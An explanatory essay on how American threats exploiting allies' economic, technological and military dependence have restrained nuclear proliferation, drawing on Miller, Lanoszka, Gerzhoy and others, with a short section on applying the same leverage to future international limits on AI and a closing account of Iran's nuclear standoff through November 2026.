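# Dependence on the United States as a source of leverage over allies, from nuclear weapons to AI

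## Nuclear restraint, alliances and the claim about dependence

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the means to make them, to states that lack them. It has been slower than American leaders of the early 1960s feared. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) counts about thirty states that at least considered getting nuclear weapons after 1945, and nine have them today. Scholars disagree about why most of the others gave up the idea. One influential explanation is that the United States forced them to.

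On this account, American threats worked mainly against dependent states, those that would lose a great deal if Washington withdrew protection, trade, aid, fuel or technology. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) that a threat of sanctions can stop a bomb programme if the threat is credible and the target depends heavily on the United States. South Korea and Taiwan both relied on American protection, and both shut down weapons programmes under American pressure in the 1970s. North Korea, an adversary with few ties that Washington could cut, built the bomb despite sanctions.

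The overall record of sanctions looks poor. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing Miller's book in the roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-9*, reports that once a programme had started, sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases (about 14 percent). They failed against South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Dependence is meant to explain where the few successes occurred and why many states that could have started a programme never did. Even the successes were incomplete. Lanoszka points out that South Korea and Taiwan both returned to suspect nuclear work after Washington had penalised them.

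### What a bomb programme needs

A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice that means uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with less than 1 percent uranium-235, so a state that wants a uranium bomb has to enrich the uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* puts the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20 percent. Power reactors commonly run on fuel well below that level, while weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 percent, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The same machines can make both reactor fuel and weapon-grade uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear 101* explains that once a country can enrich uranium, only legal prohibitions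 prevent it from making bomb material.

Reactors produce plutonium when uranium-238 in their fuel captures neutrons and eventually turns into plutonium-239. The plutonium must be separated from the rest of the spent fuel, including many highly radioactive by-products, before it can be used in a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) describes how reprocessing plants dissolve the fuel rods in nitric acid and extract the plutonium chemically. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, assumes that eight kilograms is enough for a first bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

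Enrichment and reprocessing both have civilian uses, so a government can build either kind of plant, say that it wants electricity, and come much closer to a weapon without having decided to make one. Political scientists call this hedging. Japan and West Germany acquired both technologies but did not acquire a bomb. South Korea's agreements with the United States forbid it to reprocess. Civilian nuclear power also gives foreign suppliers leverage over countries that import reactors and fuel, because the suppliers can stop providing them.

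### Safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Safeguards are the inspections and material accounts the IAEA uses to check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. They can reveal that a state has diverted material to a weapon, but they don't physically prevent it.

The main treaty in the field is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party promises not to make or acquire the weapons and accepts safeguards on all nuclear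 material in its peaceful activities. In return it keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the parties undertake to share equipment and know-how for it.

This bargain left gaps for American pressure to fill. The treaty doesn't ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can move closer to being able to build a bomb while remaining under inspection. Any member may also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The text sets no penalty for breaking the promise, so any state that wanted one had to impose it itself.

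### Security guarantees and the alliance dilemma

A security guarantee is a promise by a stronger state to defend a weaker one, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The United States has made such promises to Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, among others. A state that trusts the promise has less need for its own nuclear weapons. But the promise is hard to trust fully. Lanoszka stresses that no world government exists to enforce it and that its written terms are often vague, even though the ally's survival may depend on it. Allies therefore look for something more tangible, above all American troops in their territory.

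In the alliance dilemma, a protector's promise to defend an ally creates risks whether it is weak or strong. If the promise is weak, the ally fears abandonment in a war and may start to think about getting its own nuclear weapons. The adversary may also be encouraged to attack. A strong promise can lead the ally to press its disputes harder than it would dare to alone. This can result in what scholars call entrapment, in which the protector is drawn into a war it never wanted because it is anxious to keep its reputation for honouring promises.

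Scholars disagree about how serious the dilemma is in practice. Some think that formal treaties largely solve it. Such treaties are public, so a protector that breaks one badly damages its reputation. The difficulty of ratifying treaties makes democracies selective about what they promise, and a protector can include conditions that limit the risk of entrapment. Other scholars think that fear of abandonment is present in every alliance, whatever the treaty.

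The historical counts don't fit either camp's view well. By Lanoszka's tally, more than half of the states that considered a bomb were aligned with the United States, whereas only three (China, North Korea and Romania) had a defensive alliance with the Soviet Union. Five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered nuclear weapons by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven Warsaw Pact members. That is a lot of interest in the bomb from states that supposedly had a reliable protector. But if fear of abandonment were as strong as the pessimists suppose, far more allies should have gone on to build one. Lanoszka argues that the fear becomes dangerous when an ally sees or expects a large unilateral withdrawal of American troops.

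A protector that wants to keep its allies non-nuclear may have to deter a state from starting a weapons programme or compel it to give up one it has already begun. Compelling is usually harder. A state that gives up a programme has to close laboratories, write off its investment and let outsiders check, whereas a state that never started one can keep quiet about having been tempted. In most cases, the state with a programme has also already weighed the likely punishment and gone ahead anyway. If it started the programme because it doubted the protector's guarantee, the protector has to restore its confidence while threatening it, and a threat to leave may deepen the original fear. Gene Gerzhoy, another political scientist, argues that threats of abandonment have nonetheless worked, while Lanoszka puts more weight on economic and technological pressure.

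The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. Historians can look in the archives for the threat and the reply when a state stops a programme under pressure, but a decision not to start one may leave very little to find and might have had nothing to do with Washington.

### American policy from the 1950s to 1978

The United States did not always oppose its allies acquiring nuclear weapons. Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but through the 1950s the White House handled proliferation case by case and seriously considered letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower thought further proliferation was inevitable. Officials also disagreed about the domino effect, the extent to which one new nuclear state would prompt others to follow. Fuhrmann, in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, compares two documents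 from 1957. According to a national intelligence estimate, a nuclear France or Sweden would not necessarily set off weapons programmes elsewhere in Western Europe, but according to a CIA memorandum, it was almost certain that West Germany would follow France.

China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Miller treats this as the turning point, because the test convinced Washington that one country's bomb could lead others to build their own, and that it could not make exceptions for friendly countries and still restrain the others. A committee that President Johnson set up under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, concluded that the United States could stop proliferation. Negotiation of the NPT followed. Policy then became less strict under President Nixon, who seemed to care little about proliferation between 1969 and 1973.

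Andrew Coe, another reviewer in the roundtable, doubts this explanation. He notes that the Kennedy administration was discouraging allies from building nuclear weapons from 1961, well before the Chinese test. He also gives the Soviet Union a larger role. He argues that if Washington had let its allies build nuclear weapons, Moscow would have let its own do the same, and both would have lost influence over their allies without gaining much advantage over each other. The two superpowers therefore had a shared interest in restraining other countries. If Coe is right, some of the restraint that Miller credits to American threats depended on Soviet cooperation. But Coe is disputing why American policy changed, and he accepts that the sanctions were effective.

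India's nuclear test in May 1974 renewed concern in Washington by showing officials how easily civilian exports could contribute to a weapon. India had never signed the NPT, and it had used a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. The main supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to GAO, the congressional auditor, its members agreed, among other things, to require safeguards on their exports and to take special care with sensitive technology. Julia Macdonald, also in the roundtable, points out that the effect of American sanctions is hard to isolate because supplier countries were restricting exports at the same time.

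Congress meanwhile wrote penalties into law, in three steps.

The Symington amendment, part of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 94-329* (June 1976), cut off economic aid, military aid and training grants, and military credits and guarantees to any country that delivered or received enrichment or reprocessing equipment, materials or technology. A transfer was exempt only if both countries agreed to put the equipment under multilateral management, if such management was available, and the recipient accepted IAEA safeguards on that equipment and on all its other nuclear fuel and facilities. The president could waive the cut-off by certifying that ending the aid would seriously damage vital American interests and that he had reliable assurances that the country would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons.

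In August 1977, the Glenn amendment, part of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 95-92*, kept the exception for safeguarded equipment for enrichment transfers but removed it for reprocessing transfers, apart from a narrow allowance for international research into alternatives. A country could now lose aid for buying a reprocessing plant even if the plant would be under inspection. The amendment also cut the same aid to any state that exploded a nuclear device, other than the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. Oddly, the waiver for these offences was looser than the one for enrichment. The president had to certify that the cut-off would seriously harm non-proliferation goals or otherwise jeopardise the common defence, but he needed no assurances from the country concerned.

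The U.S. Congress's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which became law in March 1978, dealt with nuclear exports instead of aid. It was an export control, a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how go abroad. Buyers of American reactors and fuel had to promise not to use them for any nuclear explosive, and they needed American consent before reprocessing the spent fuel or passing material to a third country. States without nuclear weapons also had to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, wherever the equipment came from. This last condition applied to licence applications filed more than eighteen months after the act, from September 1979. Exports were to stop if a non-nuclear-weapon state tested a nuclear device, ended its safeguards or seriously violated them. The president could again grant exceptions, subject to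 review by Congress.

The 1978 act also promised a reliable supply of reactor fuel to countries with good non-proliferation policies, partly to discourage them from building their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. When GAO reviewed the act a few years later, it doubted that this promise was much of an incentive.

Miller argues that these laws made the American threat credible because a government considering a bomb could now know the penalty in advance, though the penalty was not automatic. President Carter found Pakistan in violation of the Symington amendment in 1979 over a secret enrichment plant, yet Pakistan received American aid between 1982 and 1990 through presidential waivers, as Hathaway notes in an account of Congress and the South Asian tests. The United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. India and Pakistan both incurred sanctions for their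 nuclear tests in May 1998, but Congress then passed three laws that eased the penalties or let the president waive them (Rennack 2001, *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions*).

Even a president determined to enforce these laws could take away only what a country was getting from the United States. A state that relied on American aid, weapons bought on credit and reactor fuel therefore had much more to lose than one that received none of these. This is the simplest reason to expect dependence to matter.

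### Why the question now arises about AI

If governments ever agree that the most capable AI systems need limits, those limits will achieve little unless they bind every country able to build or host such systems, including several American allies. Many allies get much of their advanced AI technology from American companies, or from foreign companies that use American tools, and the United States already controls some of the exports involved. But it could do to an ally's AI programme what it did to South Korea's reprocessing plans only if the ally were as dependent now as South Korea was then, the president were willing to use that dependence, and inspectors could check the limit. Because a nuclear test either happens or doesn't, a ban on testing is more straightforward to check than a limit on AI.

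## How dependence makes a threat work

A government thinking about a secret bomb programme has to guess how likely Washington is to find out and act, and how much the response would hurt. Miller's theory treats the choice as a calculation of this kind, and three quantities are enough to write it down. V is the net value of the programme to the state, meaning the security and prestige it expects from a bomb minus the cost of building one. The probability that Washington detects the programme and punishes it is p, and L is the loss the punishment would cause. The state starts a programme when

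V > p × L

Dependence raises L, because a state that gets more from the United States has more to lose. The value of p depends partly on inspectors and spies and partly on politics, since a president may know about a programme but decide to do nothing.

The table applies the rule to two states, using invented numbers. Both states want the bomb equally, so any difference in their behaviour comes from L and p.

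| State and situation | V | L | p | p × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent, weak threat | 10 | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | Starts |
| Dependent, credible threat | 10 | 40 | 0.6 | 24 | Abstains |
| Isolated, weak threat | 10 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Starts |
| Isolated, credible threat | 10 | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 | Starts |
| Dependent, programme under way, punishment now certain | 10 | 40 | 1 | 40 | Stops |

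A state is deterred when the probability of punishment exceeds V divided by L. This threshold is 0.25 for the dependent state and 1.25 for the isolated one. Since no probability can be higher than 1, the isolated state goes ahead even if it is sure to be punished. Better intelligence or a stricter law would not change its decision. To deter it, Washington would have to increase the loss, for example by persuading other countries to join the sanctions, or make the bomb less attractive.

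Dependence also gives Washington no leverage if the state thinks it will get away with the programme, as the first row shows. This is why Miller requires a credible threat as well as dependence. The laws of the 1970s helped make the threat credible. Coe notes in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues that, on Miller's theory, Washington can also do this by imposing sanctions.

### Why most recorded punishments fail

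The same calculation produces a selection effect. States that fear punishment avoid provoking it, so the states that have been punished are mainly those that did not fear it.

Suppose that ten dependent and ten isolated states, with the values in the table, consider a programme when p is 0.6. The dependent states all abstain. The isolated states all start, and Washington catches and punishes about six of them. None of the six gives up, because a loss of 8 is smaller than a value of 10. Suppose also that one more dependent state started years earlier, when p was only 0.1, and stops once Washington discovers its programme and begins to punish it. A historian who counted only the punishments would find one success in seven cases, or about 14 percent. Yet American threats would have stopped 11 of the 21 programmes that governments wanted. The numbers are invented, so the match with the real rate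 of 14 percent is not evidence for the theory. But the example shows that punishment can fail in most of the cases where Washington uses it while the threat of it still prevents a lot of proliferation.

Miller first made this argument in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He claims that since the late 1970s, when the threat became credible, only "insulated, inward-looking regimes" have pursued the bomb. Fuhrmann compares this to speeding in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues. Counting tickets is a poor way to judge a traffic law because it leaves out the drivers who obeyed the limit for fear of a fine.

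Punishment can still change the behaviour of a state that has misjudged how likely or how severe sanctions would be. Fuhrmann describes two such mistakes that Miller identifies. A state may underestimate p, the likelihood of sanctions. On Miller's account, South Korea and Taiwan did so because they began their programmes before Congress passed the laws of the 1970s. A state may also underestimate L, for instance by expecting sanctions from the United States alone and then facing them from many countries at once. Miller thinks this helps explain why Iraq backed down and why Iran did so at least for a time.

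*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* draws a similar distinction between crises that a state could have stayed out of and threats that took it by surprise. The nuclear balance should help predict the outcome only when the threat was a surprise, because a state that chose to enter a crisis had already taken the balance into account.

It is hard to say what evidence would count against this explanation of the poor record, because the theory predicts the failures and its successes are programmes that never existed. Not every abstention is a success for Washington. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) quote a Brazilian navy minister who called building a nuclear weapon "stupid" because Brazil faced no threats. A government that agreed with him would abstain whether or not it depended on the United States.

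The theory can be tested. Once the threat became credible, dependent states should have started fewer programmes, while isolated states should have carried on much as before. If sanctions were useless, there should be no such difference. Even a clear difference would leave some doubt about the cause, because *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* also suggests that dependent states are more sensitive to norms that the United States sponsors. Some of them may have adopted the American view of proliferation without considering the risk of sanctions.

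### Who would lose more from a break

So far L has measured only the ally's loss, but cutting ties usually hurts both sides. The economist Albert Hirschman examined this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which discusses Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe. Germany bought a large share of their exports, but these made up only a small share of Germany's imports. A break would therefore have hurt the smaller countries far more, which gave Germany influence over them. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye generalised the idea as asymmetric interdependence in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). When two countries depend on each other, the one that would lose less from a break has the leverage.

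Keohane and Nye also distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a country suffers from a disruption before it has time to adjust. Vulnerability is how much it still suffers after looking for alternatives. L is closer to vulnerability, at least when the ally has time to adjust. Lanoszka suggests that one measure of an ally's exposure is its trade with its protector as a share of its national income. This is easy to calculate, but it could overstate the loss to a country that can sell its goods elsewhere. It could also understate the loss to a country that relies on a small import nobody else supplies, such as fuel for a reactor already running.

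Washington's own losses from a break affect p. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that stopping a bomb is worth 20 to the United States. If it would lose 5 in a break, it has reason to carry out its threat. If it would lose 30, the threat is a bluff unless Washington also cares about its reputation with other states, and an ally that understands this will lower its estimate of p. Reverse dependence, the protector's own reliance on the ally it wants to pressure, can therefore cancel leverage that looks overwhelming when one counts only the ally's losses.

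This problem is acute with military protection, which is often what an ally most needs to keep but is very awkward for the United States to withdraw. Lanoszka notes that ending an alliance involves Congress and several parts of the government, and that about a decade passed between Nixon's overtures to China and the end of the American alliance with Taiwan. Withdrawing protection from one ally may also lead others to doubt their own guarantees.

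These costs don't remove the leverage entirely, since a protector can threaten to withdraw some of its troops without ending the alliance. A similar bargain arises when the United States demands that allies spend more on their own defence. Blankenship (2020) argues that Washington has more leverage when its threat to leave is more credible and when the ally needs more protection. He adds that hosting American troops does not necessarily make an ally complacent, because the troops often go to the allies that feel least safe.

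### Can a threat to leave stop a programme that fear of abandonment started?

Miller groups aid, trade and protection together as forms of dependence. Other scholars think the type of dependence matters a great deal, and they disagree most about threats to withdraw protection.

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a security guarantee alone may not keep an ally non-nuclear. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, explains the reasoning: an ally in a dangerous region can never be certain what its protector will do in the future, so it has reason to want both the guarantee and a bomb of its own as insurance. More reassurance cannot completely remove this motive. The protector must also make an abandonment threat, which is a threat to withdraw its troops or its guarantee unless the ally complies, and promise to maintain or strengthen its protection if the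 ally gives up the programme. Gerzhoy expects this combination to work when the ally depends heavily on its protector's military power.

Lanoszka sees a paradox in using a threat of abandonment to stop allies from seeking the bomb if fear of abandonment is what makes them seek it. He prefers economic and technological pressure, such as a threat to an ally's loans, export markets or nuclear technology. This pressure hurts the government without making the country easier to invade.

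A small addition to the model helps to test whether Gerzhoy's promise resolves the paradox. Let q be the probability that the ally loses American protection even if it gives up the programme. By complying, the ally reduces its risk of abandonment only from p to q, so it stops when

V < (p − q) × L

The dependent ally in the last row of the table has V at 10, L at 40 and p at 1. If it fully trusts the promise, q is 0 and it would lose 40 by continuing, so it stops. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the Americans will leave anyway, stopping reduces its expected loss by only 8, which is less than V, so it continues even though the threat is just as severe.

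In these terms, Lanoszka's objection is that a threat to leave may raise q by convincing the ally that its protector wants to go. It may also raise V, since a bomb is worth more to a country that expects to fight alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threat raises V to 20 and q to 0.6. Stopping then saves the ally 16, which is less than the bomb is worth to it, so it continues. Losing fuel and credit might cost the ally only 15, but the threat of this smaller penalty would make it stop if V stayed at 10 and it believed that supplies would continue once it complied.

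In principle, the promise resolves the paradox, because an ally that fears abandonment enough to want a bomb can still give it up if doing so makes abandonment much less likely. But it is hard to make the ally believe this. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this problem the assurance dilemma, and in a podcast interview, Panda (2025), *The Coercive Assurance Dilemma*, he discusses why believable promises can be as hard to make as credible threats. In an alliance, the threat and the promise can also undermine each other. Withdrawing some troops shows that the protector is serious about leaving, but it also gives the ally a reason to doubt that compliance will keep the rest.

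The protector's motives therefore matter. If it plainly wants to stay and objects only to the bomb, the ally has good reason to believe that compliance will preserve the alliance. The promise is much less credible if the protector was already reducing its forces to save money or to improve relations with the ally's enemy, because, as Lanoszka points out, those reasons may persist after the ally complies. His paradox is strongest in these cases, which include the large unilateral withdrawals that he thinks drive allies towards the bomb.

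Gerzhoy points to troop deployments and consultation on military strategy as forms of assurance, but Miller's largely favourable review asks how many troops are enough and what kind of consultation is needed. Without an answer, one could easily attribute every success to adequate assurance and every failure to inadequate assurance. Miller also asks why an ally that depends so heavily on its protector doesn't foresee the threat and avoid starting a nuclear programme. He suggests that Washington had no credible reputation for enforcing non-proliferation before the 1970s. If that is right, abandonment threats should have worked mainly on programmes that began while allies still expected leniency.

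Korda (2018) argues that either half of Gerzhoy's combination, guarantees or threats, is likely to encourage an ally to hedge if used alone. Hedging is a less serious failure than an ally building a bomb, but a hedging ally could go on to build one if it lost confidence in the guarantee.

Lanoszka acknowledges that economic pressure has limits too. Governments find ways around sanctions, nationalism can make a population willing to endure them, and an ally may have allowed for their cost before it started its nuclear programme. He expects sanctions to work best when they target the programme directly by blocking the credit, technology and materials it needs. They can also share the problem he finds in abandonment threats, because an ally whose protector cuts off its loans may well wonder whether the protector will withdraw its troops next.

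### Protection as a condition for building the bomb

Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees decide that the bomb is essential to their security. To get the bomb, a state needs both willingness and opportunity. It is willing if it faces a grave threat against which no ally offers reliable protection. It has the opportunity if it is strong compared with its adversaries or if a powerful ally shelters it.

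Opportunity matters because a bomb takes years to build, and an adversary that sees a programme under way may attack before it is finished. A weak state without a protector could not survive such an attack. A weak state whose protector reliably covers all its main security needs is safe enough to build a bomb but has little reason to want one. The weak states with both the opportunity and a reason to build one are those whose protector is strong enough to shield them but does not guarantee some of their most important security goals. On this account, the most important factors are whether the protector shares the threats the ally faces and how vulnerable the ally would be alone.

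The theory suggests another answer to Lanoszka's paradox. The fear of losing protection makes an ally more willing to build a bomb, but losing that protection could take away its chance to build one. A weak ally that defies a threat of abandonment may have to face its enemy alone before its weapon is finished. The argument is weaker for an ally that could defend itself in the meantime, or one that is already very close to a bomb.

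Miller thinks the theory fails to explain West Germany. The United States shared Bonn's only serious threat, the Soviet Union, and gave it perhaps the strongest commitment in American history, including troops and nuclear weapons on its soil. Under the theory, Bonn should not have wanted a bomb, but it did. Gerzhoy can explain this because he assumes that no guarantee ever removes doubt about the future. Monteiro and Debs could reply that a commitment that looks strong to outsiders may still leave an important goal uncovered, but they would then need a way to identify the gap before the ally starts a nuclear programme. Miller notes that Monteiro and Debs agree with Gerzhoy that American coercion contributed to the outcome.

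### Rewards follow the same arithmetic

Washington can also reward a state for staying non-nuclear. Miller argues that such inducements work less well than sanctions. Coe, in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, doubts this on theoretical grounds. Sanctions make pursuing a bomb less attractive and inducements make not pursuing one more attractive, so a reward, like a sanction, should work if it is credible and large enough.

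Miller's evidence includes France and Pakistan, where inducements failed. Coe replies that both countries expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped. A reward that an ally expects either way doesn't affect its choice, and neither does a punishment that it expects either way. Suppose Washington offers the isolated state in the table a benefit worth 12. If the state gets the benefit only by abstaining, then by going ahead it loses the 12 and faces an expected punishment of 4.8. Together these exceed the 10 it hopes to gain, so it abstains. If it expects the 12 in either case, it goes ahead, because the expected punishment alone is less than 10. Coe concludes that nobody yet knows how well inducements work under the right conditions.

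If he is right, rewards could reach the isolated states that sanctions cannot, because a state needs no existing ties with Washington to want something from it. But when a promise of reward works, Washington has to deliver the reward, whereas when a threat works, it doesn't have to punish anyone. Rewards may also tempt other states to begin a programme in order to be rewarded for stopping. Lanoszka doubts that many allies would try this, because a signal strong enough to worry Washington could also provoke the ally's enemy, and a weaker one might have no effect.

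## What the record shows for dependent and isolated states

Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* tests his theory about dependence using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He measures dependence by trade with the United States, American economic and military aid, and American troops in the country, as Coe notes in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues. The test divides the period at 1976, the year of the Symington amendment.

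In simplified form, the test fits an equation like this one:

log odds of seeking a bomb = a + b × D + c × T + d × D × T

D is a country's dependence on the United States, and T is 0 up to 1976 and 1 afterwards. b measures the effect of dependence before Congress passed the laws, and d measures how much that effect changed afterwards. c measures any later change that affected all countries alike, such as a general loss of interest in the bomb. If Miller's theory is right, dependence held countries back more after 1976 than before, so d should be negative.

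This is better than simply comparing American clients with everyone else, because clients may always have differed from other states, for instance by being richer or feeling safer. Any such constant difference is included in b and does not affect d. The method fails only if something else about dependent states changed at about the same time as the law.

In the roundtable, Miller reports that, as he expected, dependence on the United States and membership of the NPT both reduce the odds that a country will pursue the bomb. Both results are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce them, but the effects may still be small. The raw counts give a better sense of scale. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only two, Iran and Iraq, did so afterwards. Counting up to 2000,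 that is a fall from about one new programme every two years to about one a decade. Neither Iran nor Iraq depended much on Washington at the time.

There were so few programmes that reclassifying one or two countries can greatly change the strength of the evidence. Suppose that four of the programmes begun between 1960 and 1980 belonged to dependent states. If such states had kept starting programmes at the same rate, the chance that none would start one in the next twenty years would have been about one in fifty. If only two belonged to dependent states, the chance would have been about one in seven, which is weak evidence that anything had changed. South Korea and Taiwan clearly count as dependent. Pakistan is harder to place because it took American aid but also had friendly relations with China.

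The fall also looks too large for the theory to explain alone. Unless nearly all the earlier programmes belonged to dependent states, other states must have started fewer as well. A drop among those other states from, say, five programmes to two could easily be luck, but it could also mean that something besides American threats was discouraging governments everywhere. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concludes that the deterrent effect of sanctions "largely accounts" for the decline, which allows for other causes.

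### Sanctions against programmes already under way

Fuhrmann reports three successes among 22 cases, which fits the selection effect, but 22 cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the cases were independent, they would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 35 percent. They are not really independent, because on Miller's theory each use of sanctions makes the next threat more credible.

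What counts as a success is also debatable. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Fuhrmann lists South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and, at least temporarily, Iran as states that backed down after sanctions, one more than the count of three. A scholar who leaves out temporary restraint, or restraint that followed a military defeat, will get a lower number. Reclassifying a single case changes the rate from 14 percent to 9 or 18 percent.

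Long sanctions campaigns did no better than short ones. Fuhrmann's examples of failure include sanctions on South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and on North Korea from 2002 onwards, and a much shorter attempt against Pakistan in 1977 and 1978.

Miller attributes the exceptions to miscalculation. Macdonald questions this explanation for Taiwan, whose government may have believed the American threats all along. It may have continued its nuclear work because it expected Washington to abandon it whatever it did, or because it thought it could keep the work secret. Miller infers a government's beliefs largely from whether it complied, but Macdonald points out that a government can believe a threat and still defy it.

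### Allies with guarantees

Studies of security guarantees are also relevant, since many of the states that depend most on the United States are its allies. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) finds support for the common view that a nuclear guarantee makes an ally less inclined to develop its own weapons. Historical counts seem to suggest otherwise. Gerzhoy finds that 12 of 27 American client states, or 44 percent, explored or sought the bomb. Lanoszka finds that more than half of all the states that considered the bomb were aligned with Washington. Both findings are difficult to reconcile with the view that a guarantee is enough to keep an ally from considering nuclear weapons.

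The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the United States gives guarantees mainly to states in danger, and those states would be unusually interested in the bomb without any guarantee. Counting bomb programmes among allies is a little like counting illnesses among people who have seen a doctor. A statistical study can try to correct for this by comparing protected and unprotected states that face similar threats, but it can adjust only for threats it measures well.

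The counts also combine different kinds of behaviour. A cabinet that commissions a study of nuclear weapons has explored the bomb, but may be years away from a programme. The counts also cover decades when, on Miller's account, allies had little reason to expect punishment. He notes in the roundtable that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s. Gerzhoy's 12 clients are therefore evidence against the view that protection alone keeps allies non-nuclear, but not against the view that protection works when the ally could lose it.

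Miller's measure has a related problem. American troops make a country more dependent, so it has more to lose by defying Washington, but they also make it safer, so it has less need of a bomb. If a country hosts thousands of American troops and never starts a nuclear programme, either effect could be the reason. In the previous section's calculation, the troops raise L and lower V at the same time.

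The best answer to this is the comparison before and after 1976. If troops worked only by making allies feel safe, they should have had about the same effect in the 1960s as in the 1980s, and the new laws should have made no difference. This assumes that allies trusted American protection about equally in both periods. If they trusted it more in the 1980s, reassurance would explain some of the change that Miller attributes to sanctions.

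### Adversaries with little to lose

North Korea, Iraq, Libya and Iran had few ties that Washington could cut. Macdonald lists all four as American policy failures that Miller's theory can explain, because unilateral US sanctions could not hurt them enough.

All four nevertheless accepted limits at some point, as Miller describes in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Iraq dismantled its programmes for weapons of mass destruction after losing the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under the Agreed Framework, which promised it benefits including eased sanctions. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief and informal security assurances. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015.

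Isolation therefore made these governments hard to move with penalties the United States could impose by itself, but they were still vulnerable to some other kinds of pressure. Iraq and Iran faced sanctions from many countries, so they stood to lose much more than their trade with America. North Korea and Libya agreed to restrain themselves in return for something they wanted, which fits Coe's view that inducements work when they are credible and generous enough. Jacob (2023), in *Understanding Nuclear Restraint*, studied Iraq, Libya, Iran and Taiwan and found that sanctions had at times played a significant intermediary role in ending programmes by limiting their resources or affecting the motives behind them.

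It is hard to say how much sanctions contributed to this restraint. Iraq had just lost a war and might have disarmed even without an embargo.

The later history of these deals suggests another reason threats fail against adversaries. A threat works only if the target expects to escape punishment by complying. As Miller recounts in the CNAS commentary, severe sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it had disarmed, and the United States invaded in 2003. Washington repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised North Korea, which meanwhile started a secret enrichment programme. NATO, with American backing, bombed the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi's forces during the 2011 war in which he lost power. In 2018 the Trump administration left the agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was still complying.

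Trust could therefore explain some of the difference between dependent and isolated states that Miller attributes to dependence. An ally has more to lose from defying the United States, but it may also more readily believe that Washington will leave it alone once it complies. An adversary has to consider that the United States may want to remove its government as well as its weapons. But mistrust caused by the events of 2003, 2011 and 2018 cannot explain why these four states began their programmes, which all started long before then.

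Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that before June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The 2015 agreement had set a limit of 3.67 percent. Iran denies that it wants a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and strikes hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have had no access to Iran's other facilities, so the IAEA does not know what has happened to the stockpile. That same month, its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

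The IAEA also has a newer concern, an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let inspectors see, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that there were no signs of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities. But Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to an Arabic-language report in Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

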